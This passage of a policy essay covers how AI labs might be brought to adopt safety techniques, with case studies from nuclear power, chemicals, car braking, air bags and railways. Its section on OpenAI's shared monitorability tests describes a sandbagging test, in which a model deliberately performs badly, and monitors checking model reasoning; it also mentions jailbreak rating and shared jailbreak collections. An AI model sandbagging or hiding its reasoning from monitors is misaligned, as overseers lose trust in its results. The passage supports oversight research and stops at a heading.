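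The Forum has also published a common framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is, in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. An assessor scores how much dangerous cyber capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and use. A lab can then fix the worst problems first. The framework is open for public comment until December 21, 2026, and the Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

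### OpenAI's shared tests

In April 2026, OpenAI open-sourced most of the tests behind its monitorability research, along with the code that calculates the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). It hoped that other frontier labs would start reporting how easy their models' reasoning is to monitor. It had to leave out the tests that depend on private or restricted data.

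They also shared the fix for a fault that could have misled other labs. Some of the tests compare 30 of a model's answers to a problem with 30 more given after the researchers change something, such as by adding a hint. If the change makes the model misbehave more often, a monitor should be able to find the cause in the model's written reasoning. But with so few answers, the model may seem to misbehave more often just by chance, in which case there is no cause for the monitor to find.

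This had happened in a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Late in one training run, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the test was scoring the monitor on random mistakes, which made the model's reasoning seem harder to monitor. The new method uses 60% of the answers to decide whether there is a real effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. When it finds too few real effects, it reports no score. A lab that had built its own version of the test might have spent weeks investigating the same false alarm.

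Another lab would still have work to do, because OpenAI's example program uses simulated answers in place of a real model's, and the company won't maintain it. The release reduces the work of measuring monitorability, but a lab that chooses a smaller, easier-to-monitor model still incurs the monitorability tax.

### Cheaper computing

Few of these projects reduce a lab's running cost, so a government might consider paying part of that cost directly. It could do this as a customer, as the US government did when it bought cars with air bags before the law required them. It could also make computing cheaper.

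*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a subsidy that makes computing cheaper would affect safety. In the model, competing developers divide their spending between performance, which helps them beat their rivals, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. When the developers are all alike, the subsidy makes them safer only if extra spending improves safety faster than it improves performance. Otherwise, it makes a disaster more likely.

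Choosing whom to subsidize is also difficult. In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the risk of disaster as low as the government likes. With smaller subsidies, helping a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually reduces the risk, but helping one that is only slightly more worried often increases it. Sometimes it is better to help the most productive developer. These results come from calculations with assumed values, so they show what can go wrong but can't be used to decide how much to spend. A government would also have trouble applying them, because every lab that wanted the money would claim to be more worried about safety than its rivals.

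A safer plan is for the government to help pay only for computing that a particular safety technique uses. Suppose the lab with the $10 billion bill moves the riskiest 2% of its work to a smaller model whose reasoning is easier to monitor. In the earlier example, this made the work one and a half times as expensive, so $200 million of computing would cost $300 million. The government could pay half of the extra $100 million once an outside evaluator confirmed that the work ran on the smaller model.

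A lab that would have made the change anyway could still spend the $50 million elsewhere. The government could avoid this by paying only for increases over last year's level, but then it would pay the full amount to labs that had waited and nothing to those that had adopted the technique early. A fairer scheme would offer every lab the same rate for a new technique from a fixed date and end the payments after two or three years, when the technique should be cheaper.

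### Security against the most capable states

Money alone won't solve some problems. The highest of the security levels for model weights set out by RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, is SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions that are best at hacking. In its review of its scaling policy, Anthropic quotes RAND's judgment that reaching SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community."

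A government could use intelligence reports to warn labs about planned attacks, help them check the backgrounds of key staff, and have its own hackers test their defenses. The labs could share the cost of designing secure hardware and data centers, though each would still have to pay to build its own.

Public help is easier to justify here than for most techniques, because a hostile state's theft of a model could harm the whole country as well as the lab. But officials who share secrets with a lab will probably expect some influence over it in return, and a lab that depends on their help will find it hard to refuse. The two sides should write down in advance what the government can ask for.

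### Why should taxpayers help rich companies?

A company that spends $10 billion a year on inference can afford to spend $20 million debugging a filter, and many taxpayers would reasonably ask why they should pay for it instead. The oil companies' example supports their objection. Four rich companies put up $1 billion without a subsidy because they needed drilling permits.

The argument for public funding, even though it would help rich companies, is that most of the benefit goes to the public and a lab that could pay may still refuse. If taxpayers paid for the debugging once in the two-lab game, the protection they got from both labs would be worth far more than they paid.

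That reply is convincing only while the government has no cheaper way to get the labs to act. If it can require the technique, or charge the labs a levy in proportion to their computing, it can get the same protection without general taxation. Public money is best spent on tools that anyone can use, such as Inspect, and on help that only a government can give, such as threat intelligence. A large lab should normally pay its own running costs. A temporary subsidy makes sense when the danger is urgent and a law would take years.

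When taxpayers help fund a technique, they should get something back. The government can require the labs to match its money, publish the fixes and report what the technique costs them to run. The cost reports would also give the government better figures for its next decision.

### When sharing isn't working

A shared tool can be widely praised but little used. Downloads are a poor measure of adoption, because people often try free software once and forget about it. An organization giving up its own version, as Apollo did, is stronger evidence. For OpenAI's monitorability tests, a useful sign of adoption would be other labs publishing their scores when they release new models. OpenAI has promised to keep publishing its own scores, but it would have had those without sharing the tests.

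Poor maintenance usually shows before a tool stops working. Reported faults stay open for months, one unpaid volunteer makes most of the repairs, or the tests no longer work with the newest models. Tests of dangerous capabilities also go out of date when models can pass nearly all of them. The sponsors should then either pay for new tests or say publicly that they are abandoning the project, so that nobody relies on it.

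The hardest failure to see is a lab that contributes to a pool but doesn't use what the pool produces. Membership dues are tiny for a frontier lab and give it a good reputation whether or not its engineers ever install a fix. An outside evaluator could check for this by randomly picking 20 jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum's shared collection, a month after members received them, and trying each one on every member's public models. If a jailbreak still works on one lab's model after the other labs have fixed it, that lab is paying dues but not using the shared jailbreaks to protect its users.

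## Agreeing to adopt at the same time

A lab that adopts a technique alone can lose customers to rivals that don't use it. If every lab adopts it on the same date, customers who dislike the technique can't avoid it by switching labs.

An agreement removes only this sales penalty. Each lab still has to run the technique, and in the two-lab game the labs only break even unless they also share the debugging, in which case each comes out $100 million ahead. The agreement also tempts labs to cheat, because a lab that signs and then quietly holds off on adopting gains $150 million if the labs haven't shared the debugging.

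### What the agreement has to settle

The signatories must decide whether to require a technique or a result. A promise to run a weapons filter is easy to check, but a lab can keep it with a filter that catches almost nothing. A promise to block at least 95% of a secret set of test attacks, while refusing no more than one harmless question in 1,000, is harder to fake and lets each lab switch to a cheaper design. Requiring a result is therefore usually better when a technique is immature, as long as the labs accept the same test. If no such test exists, the agreement can require a technique for now and set a date for replacing that requirement.

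The agreement also needs a deadline that covers models already on sale. Otherwise a lab could release an unfiltered model the week before the deadline and keep selling it for a year.

Once labs agree to adopt a technique together, somebody has to check that they do, and the penalty for cheating has to outweigh the gain. If a lab gains $150 million by not adopting and the checker has a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $300 million. A more reliable check allows a smaller penalty. Each lab could deposit the money when it signs the agreement, so that nobody has to sue to collect it.

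Companies outside the agreement can undo it. Suppose two members share the debugging, and a third company stays out and takes $60 million in revenue from each. Each member still gains $40 million by adopting, so the agreement can survive. If the outsider takes more than $100 million from each, both members would have been better off not adopting. An agreement therefore has to cover most of the market, or large customers have to insist on buying from members.

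### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical companies responded with a safety program called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept its principles and work toward six codes of practice, on subjects such as preventing pollution and avoiding accidents. The codes described how to manage a plant but set no limits on its emissions. Members reported their own progress, and the program had no explicit penalties for ignoring the codes.

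King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a program's reputation without doing what it requires.

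Later results were more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the program. But their companion study of industrial accidents found that membership reduced accidents by more than half. One likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, a weak agreement may work for a technique that protects the lab itself but fail for a weapons filter, which mostly protects people outside it.

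### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, America's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them among the utilities' chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. A poor grade also costs the utility money, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the grades when it sets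 premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership.

INPO can also take its criticism of a company's managers to the board. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's leadership was to blame, according to Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The company's two top executives soon left.

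The industry's record improved. In 1980, the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. Plants went from producing about 56% of their maximum output to about 90%. INPO was not the only cause, because federal rules also became stricter and new owners had stronger reasons to keep plants running. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked changes in the electricity market to a 10% rise in plants' operating performance. Peer review also failed to catch a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over years of visits from INPO and federal inspectors.

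Utilities had two unusually good reasons to be frank with one another. Another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their plants, and in INPO's early years most of them were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers. AI labs may share the first reason, but they compete for the same customers and researchers, so few would let a rival's engineers watch them train a model. They would probably need a neutral team to inspect them, such as the embedded evaluators who now work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

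### The emergency-braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market agreed to make it standard on nearly all their lighter cars and trucks by September 1, 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, brokered the pledge together with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. NHTSA expected the pledge to put the system in new cars three years sooner than a formal rule could.

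The carmakers promised a result that outsiders could test. The system had to slow a car by at least 10 miles an hour in one of two low-speed tests, or by 5 miles an hour in both. Each company reported every year how many of its new vehicles had the system, and NHTSA and the Insurance Institute published each company's figures. A carmaker that missed the target would be embarrassed but not fined.

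By 2020, ten of the 20 carmakers had met the target of fitting automatic emergency brakes to 95% of their new vehicles, and all 20 met it in the production year that began at the deadline. A research partnership between carmakers and NHTSA reported in 2025 that the brakes had reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023.

Some of this would have happened without a pledge. Drivers benefit from brakes that prevent crashes, so carmakers could advertise them, and the Insurance Institute was already giving better safety ratings to cars that had them. The pledge probably led carmakers to adopt the brakes sooner.

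The carmakers' voluntary agreement also set a low standard and didn't require cars to detect pedestrians. In April 2024, NHTSA issued a much stricter rule. From September 2029, new cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The main trade group for carmakers, including companies that had kept the voluntary agreement, sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule, arguing that available technology couldn't meet it.

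### Why two of the agreements did better

Outsiders could see what each company was doing under INPO and the braking pledge, while Responsible Care's members reported on themselves. Regulators could also impose something worse on the nuclear and car companies. Almost every competitor joined each agreement, so customers couldn't easily find a supplier that had stayed out.

Penalties mattered, but they didn't have to be fines. When a technique already benefits the company that uses it, a higher insurance premium or a published table of laggards can be enough. The braking pledge is therefore weak evidence that labs would keep a similar promise about weapons filters, which protect outsiders, as pollution controls do. Without penalties, the chemical companies' promise on pollution seems to have achieved nothing.

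### A standards authority for AI

OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026, that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Amodei called that month for companies to coordinate on testing and audits.

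Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would write rules on how labs test models before release and how they report incidents, and would decide who is qualified to audit the labs. The working group was also discussing whether the authority should test models itself, as a center in the US Commerce Department now does, according to the Chinese financial news site Jinrongjie (金融界, 2026).

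The model for the plan is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and punishes violations, and the members pay for it through fees. But American law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so a broker that objects to a rule can't just resign and keep trading. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also has to approve most of FINRA's rules.

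The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so the companies decided to go ahead without the government. The new body would do work similar to FINRA's but lack the legal powers FINRA uses to make brokers comply.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stays out, it can sell a model without the tests that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to run, and the members will still face a smaller version of the sales penalty that the agreement was supposed to remove.

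### The White House Accord

Zuckerberg supported a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Zuckerberg proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it, according to reports that Stan (2026) cites in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

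*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

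The original text gave no dates. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The companies and the task force set no deadline for auditors to finish any work.

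| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly all firms that sell securities to the public | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Government's role | Requires membership and approves most rules | None | A task force agrees on dates with the companies |
| Who checks | FINRA's own examiners | Certified outside auditors, and possibly the authority itself | An auditor that each company hires |
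| Penalty for breaking the rules | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Not announced | None announced |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the administration had announced no way to enforce it. The accord has wider membership than the planned authority but requires much less. Its deadlines concern teams, meetings and documents, and each company can set its own minimum standards. One signatory could block most biology questions while another blocked none, and both could meet every deadline. The accord therefore does almost nothing to reduce the sales a company loses by using a weapons filter. It may help with outside auditing, since all six companies now have to accept some form of auditing at about the same time.

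### Who pays the auditors

As far as anyone has announced, the companies pay for adoption themselves. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits each company to "hire an external auditor", with no mention of public money or a shared fund.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a lab's controls and then approve them. The gap she describes is real, though her firm sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favored accredited companies like hers.

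In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported that dirty plants were within the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy on a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

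The accord's signatories could copy this by paying into a fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors. If each audit took 20 specialists a year at $1 million each, enough to compete with some lab salaries, it would cost $20 million. That is 0.2% of the $10 billion that the imaginary lab spends on answering users. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few groups can evaluate a frontier model. But the labs could at least give up the right to choose their auditor and to dismiss one whose findings they dislike.

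### The competition-law problem

Much of competition law is meant to stop agreements between rivals, so labs that agree on safety have to be careful. American courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes joint safety work that labs might do, including developing tests, attacking one another's models to find weaknesses, reporting incidents, exchanging safety methods and setting open technical standards. Courts would usually judge this work under the rule of reason, and it has a good chance of surviving. A coordinated pause is much riskier legally. If labs agree to stop developing a type of model until they have fixed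 a danger, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offense. Felstead thinks such a pause might also be the most useful safety measure available.

An agreement to adopt a filter by a certain date falls between these cases. Members can reasonably promise to have the filter no later than January 1, but they shouldn't promise that nobody will have it earlier or build a better one. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing to introduce new devices only on a common date. The companies settled without admitting to the accusation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement.

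The law also limits what members can do to companies that don't join. Members can publish a list of who has joined, and each customer can decide how to respond. But if the labs and their chip suppliers agreed to stop dealing with a company that refused to join, a court might call that an illegal boycott. The labs also can't safely agree to raise their prices to cover the filter's cost.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, and cited airlines as an industry where rivals help one another with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination need government support. The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant sharing tests and incident reports and Amodei meant agreements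 to slow down.

Government encouragement does not necessarily provide legal protection. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the US Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials did not excuse an agreement to fix prices. A later administration or a customer could therefore still sue the labs over an accord signed at the White House.

Felstead proposes several ways to give the labs more certainty. Congress could amend a law that already protects joint research. Under that law, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects and limit damages to the actual loss instead of the usual triple amount. But the law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow, temporary exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger. The Justice Department can also review a proposal in advance and say how it would apply antitrust law.

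The quickest remedy would be new guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson voted against the withdrawal and later became the commission's chair. He is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the White House Accord, so he is well placed to raise the problem.

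Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower exemption. Claims Journal reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In September, someone familiar with the bill said it had become part of the annual defense bill. The exemption would make it safer for companies to share debugging, but as described it wouldn't cover a joint pause.

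### Can the labs police themselves?

Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires bank supervisors and backs them with large fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually apply to join them, and that one who earns as much will depend on the same investors. He compares embedded evaluators instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

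The argument about money is strong, and a shared fund with independently assigned auditors would answer only part of it. The fund could pay auditors well without letting a lab reward a favorable report, but auditors could still hope for a job at the lab later. Banning them from joining a lab for two years after auditing it would help, if they were paid enough to accept the ban.

Supporters of self-regulation can reply that, for now, there would often be no rules without it. Trump opposes new restrictions on AI, and Congress has been slow to act. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify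 these steps" in law over time. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, is more skeptical and points to recent cases in which AI models hacked other organizations' systems.

The older agreements support the reply about speed. The utilities set up INPO within nine months of an accident, and the carmakers fitted emergency brakes years before a federal rule would have required them. But INPO had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, and the carmakers faced one that could write a rule if they failed. AI companies face no comparable threat from the current administration, so the accord is more like Responsible Care.

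An agreement is still worth choosing when a handful of labs hold most of the market, they are holding back mainly for fear of losing customers, and outsiders can test whether each lab has complied. It can be ready before a law, and legislators can learn from it what works. The labs should set it to expire after two or three years, so that they have to show results or ask for a law, and nobody assumes the agreement is permanent.

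### How a weak agreement gives itself away

The accord's first deadline will provide some evidence, but a company could meet it and tell the public almost nothing by announcing only that it has hired an auditor, without giving the auditor's name, the scope of the audit or a date for the report. The minimum standards due in January will be more informative if they contain numbers, such as the share of test attacks a model must block, because a company can't break a standard that requires only "appropriate" controls.

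Over a longer period, outsiders should compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did. If the labs that join have worse records than those that don't, and fail to catch up, they are probably using the agreement to improve their reputations. The same suspicion applies if every member passes every audit. INPO gives some plants poor grades, and a standards authority that never criticizes a lab probably isn't inspecting them closely.

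Members may also weaken the agreement by asking for exceptions whenever an outsider releases a competing model, or by moving risky work to products that the rules don't cover. If one lab relaxes its filter and the others follow within weeks, the agreement no longer protects anyone from the sales penalty, and the labs that want to keep their filters will need something stronger than a promise from their competitors.

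## When to make a technique compulsory: railways, cars and aircraft

A mandate binds both labs that would refuse to sign an agreement and labs that would sign and cheat, so it can work even when most of the benefit goes to the public. But a government that requires an immature technique also imposes the technique's faults on everyone. Four examples from railways, cars and airliners had very different results.

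### Railway couplers and brakes

In the 1880s, American railway workers joined most freight cars with a link and pin. A man stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. To slow the train, brakemen walked along the roofs and turned a hand brake on each car. In 1893, accidents injured one trainman in nine and killed one in 115 (McDonald, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, 1993). Coupling caused 44% of the casualties.

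Railways had already fitted many passenger trains with automatic couplers, which locked when two cars bumped together, and air brakes, which let the engineer slow the whole train from the locomotive. Passenger cars usually stayed together, but freight cars traveled over other companies' lines, so the first railway to convert its freight cars got little for its money. A worker still had to stand between the cars to join a new coupler to an old one with a link and pin. If trains were assembled at random, converting half of all cars would make only a quarter of the couplings automatic, and converting a tenth would make only 1% automatic. Air brakes had a similar problem, because a car without an air pipe cut off the brakes on every car behind it.

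By 1893 the equipment was fairly mature. The car builders' association had chosen a standard type of coupler in 1887, and conflicting state laws had persuaded some railways that one federal rule would be better for them. The Safety Appliance Act gave railways until January 1898 to fit automatic couplers to all cars in interstate traffic, and air brakes to enough cars for the engineer to control each train. Congress let the railways' association propose the standard height for couplers, but a federal commission would set it if the association missed its deadline. Many railways weren't ready by 1898, and the commission granted extensions until August 1900.

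| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed while coupling | Injured while coupling | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 49 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 29 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 20 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 11 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 11 |

Not all of this improvement came from the law. Deaths fell from 310 to 181 in the first year, when few railways can have changed their couplers and a depression had reduced traffic. The drop in the injury rate between 1900 and 1902, just after the final deadline, is better evidence of the law's effect. Britain had no similar requirement, and one member of Parliament complained that coupling accidents there had risen by more than 2,000 while the American total fell (Hansard's *Railway couplings*).

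The railways paid for the equipment themselves. Until then, much of the harm from delay had fallen on their workers, who lost fingers and hands. The law gave early adopters one advantage. According to a newspaper summary, *Safety Appliances on Cars*, a railway that had equipped its own trains could refuse other companies' cars if they lacked suitable brakes. Late adopters therefore risked losing business, at no cost to taxpayers.

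Congress and the commission also tightened the rule as the equipment spread. From 1903, half the cars in a train had to have power brakes. The commission raised the share to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

### General Motors goes first

In 1970 General Motors (GM) told the government that it would have air bags in all its cars by 1975. Three years later it cut its production plan for 1974 and 1975 from 1 million cars with air bags to 150,000, blaming tooling problems and the way the government set standards. It built about 10,000, all large models, before it stopped in 1976. These figures come from *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

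GM charged between $225 and $315 for the air bag option and lost money on each one, as Abeles (2004) recounts in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*. Some dealers didn't stock the cars, and others talked customers out of buying them. GM later told Congress that it had advertised the air bags in newspapers and given dealers a ten-minute film.

Low sales also kept the cost of air bags high. A 1982 estimate that Abeles cites put the price of an air-bag system at $1,100 if a manufacturer made 10,000, $500 at 100,000 and $185 at 2 million. Abeles fitted a standard learning curve to the published estimates, and his middle estimate is that each doubling of production cuts the unit cost by about 13%. He had few data points and offers the curve only as an illustration.

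GM had prepared its factories for a rule that would have made its rivals buy air bags too. Without that rule, GM never reached the volume it needed to recover what it had spent on equipment and engineering.

### A rule that kept changing

The government had planned to require "passive restraints", which protect people in the front seats without them having to do anything. Air bags qualified, and so did seat belts that wrapped around the occupant automatically.

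| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1972 | All cars built after August 15, 1975, must have passive restraints |
| 1975 | The deadline moves back a year |
| 1976 | A new transportation secretary suspends the requirement and proposes a trial with up to 500,000 cars |
| 1977 | His successor cancels the trial and sets deadlines for the 1982 to 1984 models |
| 1981 | The next administration delays the rule, then repeals it |
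| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the repeal |
| 1984 | A new rule phases in passive restraints by the 1990 models |
| 1991 | Congress requires air bags in all new cars by September 1997 and in light trucks a year later |

In his 1983 opinion for the Supreme Court, Justice Byron White counted about 60 official notices on the rule requiring air bags or automatic seat belts in cars (White, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*). In 1977 the regulator, NHTSA, had expected carmakers to put air bags in 60% of cars. By 1981 they were planning to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, and repealed it. The court held that the agency hadn't adequately justified the repeal and that, if detachable belts were the problem, it should at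 least have considered requiring air bags.

The 1984 rule still let companies choose between automatic belts and air bags. It applied to 10% of each company's cars from September 1986, then 25%, 40% and finally 100%. A car with an air bag counted as one and a half cars, so a company that made a million 1989 models could comply by equipping 400,000 with automatic belts or about 267,000 with air bags. The government would drop the rule if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws by April 1989, and carmakers lobbied hard for those laws. The condition was not met, but the laws they helped to pass greatly increased seat-belt use.

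Among the 1990 models, about 6 million cars had automatic belts and 2.3 million had air bags. But drivers disliked the automatic belts, and carmakers had begun to compete on safety. Chrysler's chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had fought air bags in the 1970s as president of Ford. He now put them in all of Chrysler's American-made cars and appeared in advertisements with people air bags had saved. When Congress required air bags in 1991, more than a third of new cars already had one on the driver's side.

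Carmakers passed most of the cost on to buyers. Abeles finds that they tended to raise prices most on expensive models and spread the increase over several years, with little effect on total sales. GM, which had lost money by going first in the 1970s, followed Chrysler and Ford this time.

### The government as a customer

Between the repeal and the new mandate, the government helped restart the market for air bags by buying cars fitted with them. It ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's air bags for federal employees and paid an estimated $1,050 extra for each, according to *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. That comes to $5.25 million. The Defense Department bought 300 more, the government ordered another 1,500 in the 1987 model year, and NHTSA paid to fit air bags to 539 police cars.

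By March 1989, these government-sponsored vehicles had driven about 315 million miles, and their air bags had inflated in 167 crashes. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles* (Roberts 1989) reports no case in which a bag failed to inflate when it should have. Two bags had gone off in parked, empty cars, and engineers changed both designs. GAO had warned that the fleet would be too small to prove how many lives air bags saved. But the fleet could show whether a carmaker could build air bags, whether they were reliable and whether drivers would accept them.

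Ford then offered air bags to the public and sold between 10,000 and 12,000 cars with them in the first year. It was still losing money on the air bags at $815 each, but the government's order had paid for some of the early production and testing, and other buyers could see the results.

A government could do the same for AI by paying extra for models with a new monitoring system and publishing the faults it finds. This would be most useful while a technique still has too many unknown faults to mandate.

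### The children the tests missed

The first air bags were dangerous to people who sat too close to them. A passenger air bag could strike a baby in a rear-facing seat, or a child who had slid forward during braking, hard enough to kill. NHTSA confirmed 296 deaths caused by air bags between 1990 and 2009, including 191 children. The yearly number rose from one in 1990 to 52 in 1997 as air bags spread.

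Overall, air bags were still saving many more people than they killed, but the results differed greatly between drivers and passengers. In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers. It had also identified 31 crashes in which a passenger's air bag had killed a child, or about one child killed for every five passengers saved.

GM engineers had discussed the danger to children and people sitting out of position in a 1972 paper, *Special Problems and Considerations in the Development of Air Cushion Restraint Systems*. GAO, Congress's auditor, also warned about people sitting out of position in *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979). But the Office of Technology Assessment judged the problem insignificant in its chapter, partly because GM's 10,000 cars had a good record. The government's fleet couldn't have settled the question, because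 its Tempos had air bags only for the driver and federal employees rarely drove children to work. Similarly, an AI lab that tests a new filter only on its own office staff could miss how the filter affects a toxicologist.

The official crash test had made the problem worse. Air bags had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, so manufacturers built powerful ones. In 1997 NHTSA allowed an alternative test that gentler bags could pass. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) found that children in the front seat were 45% less likely to die in a frontal crash with the new bags than with the old ones, and that deaths caused by air bags in low-speed crashes fell by 83%. The redesign didn't noticeably reduce protection for adults overall.

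Frontal air bags saved 4,330 lives in 2019 and have saved 70,059 in total, according to NHTSA estimates quoted by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). These figures estimate how many more people would have died without the bags, so they are less certain than the count of deaths, but they leave little doubt that the mandate was worthwhile. The government could have avoided many of the children's deaths by also testing what an air bag did to a small passenger.

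### The car that wouldn't start

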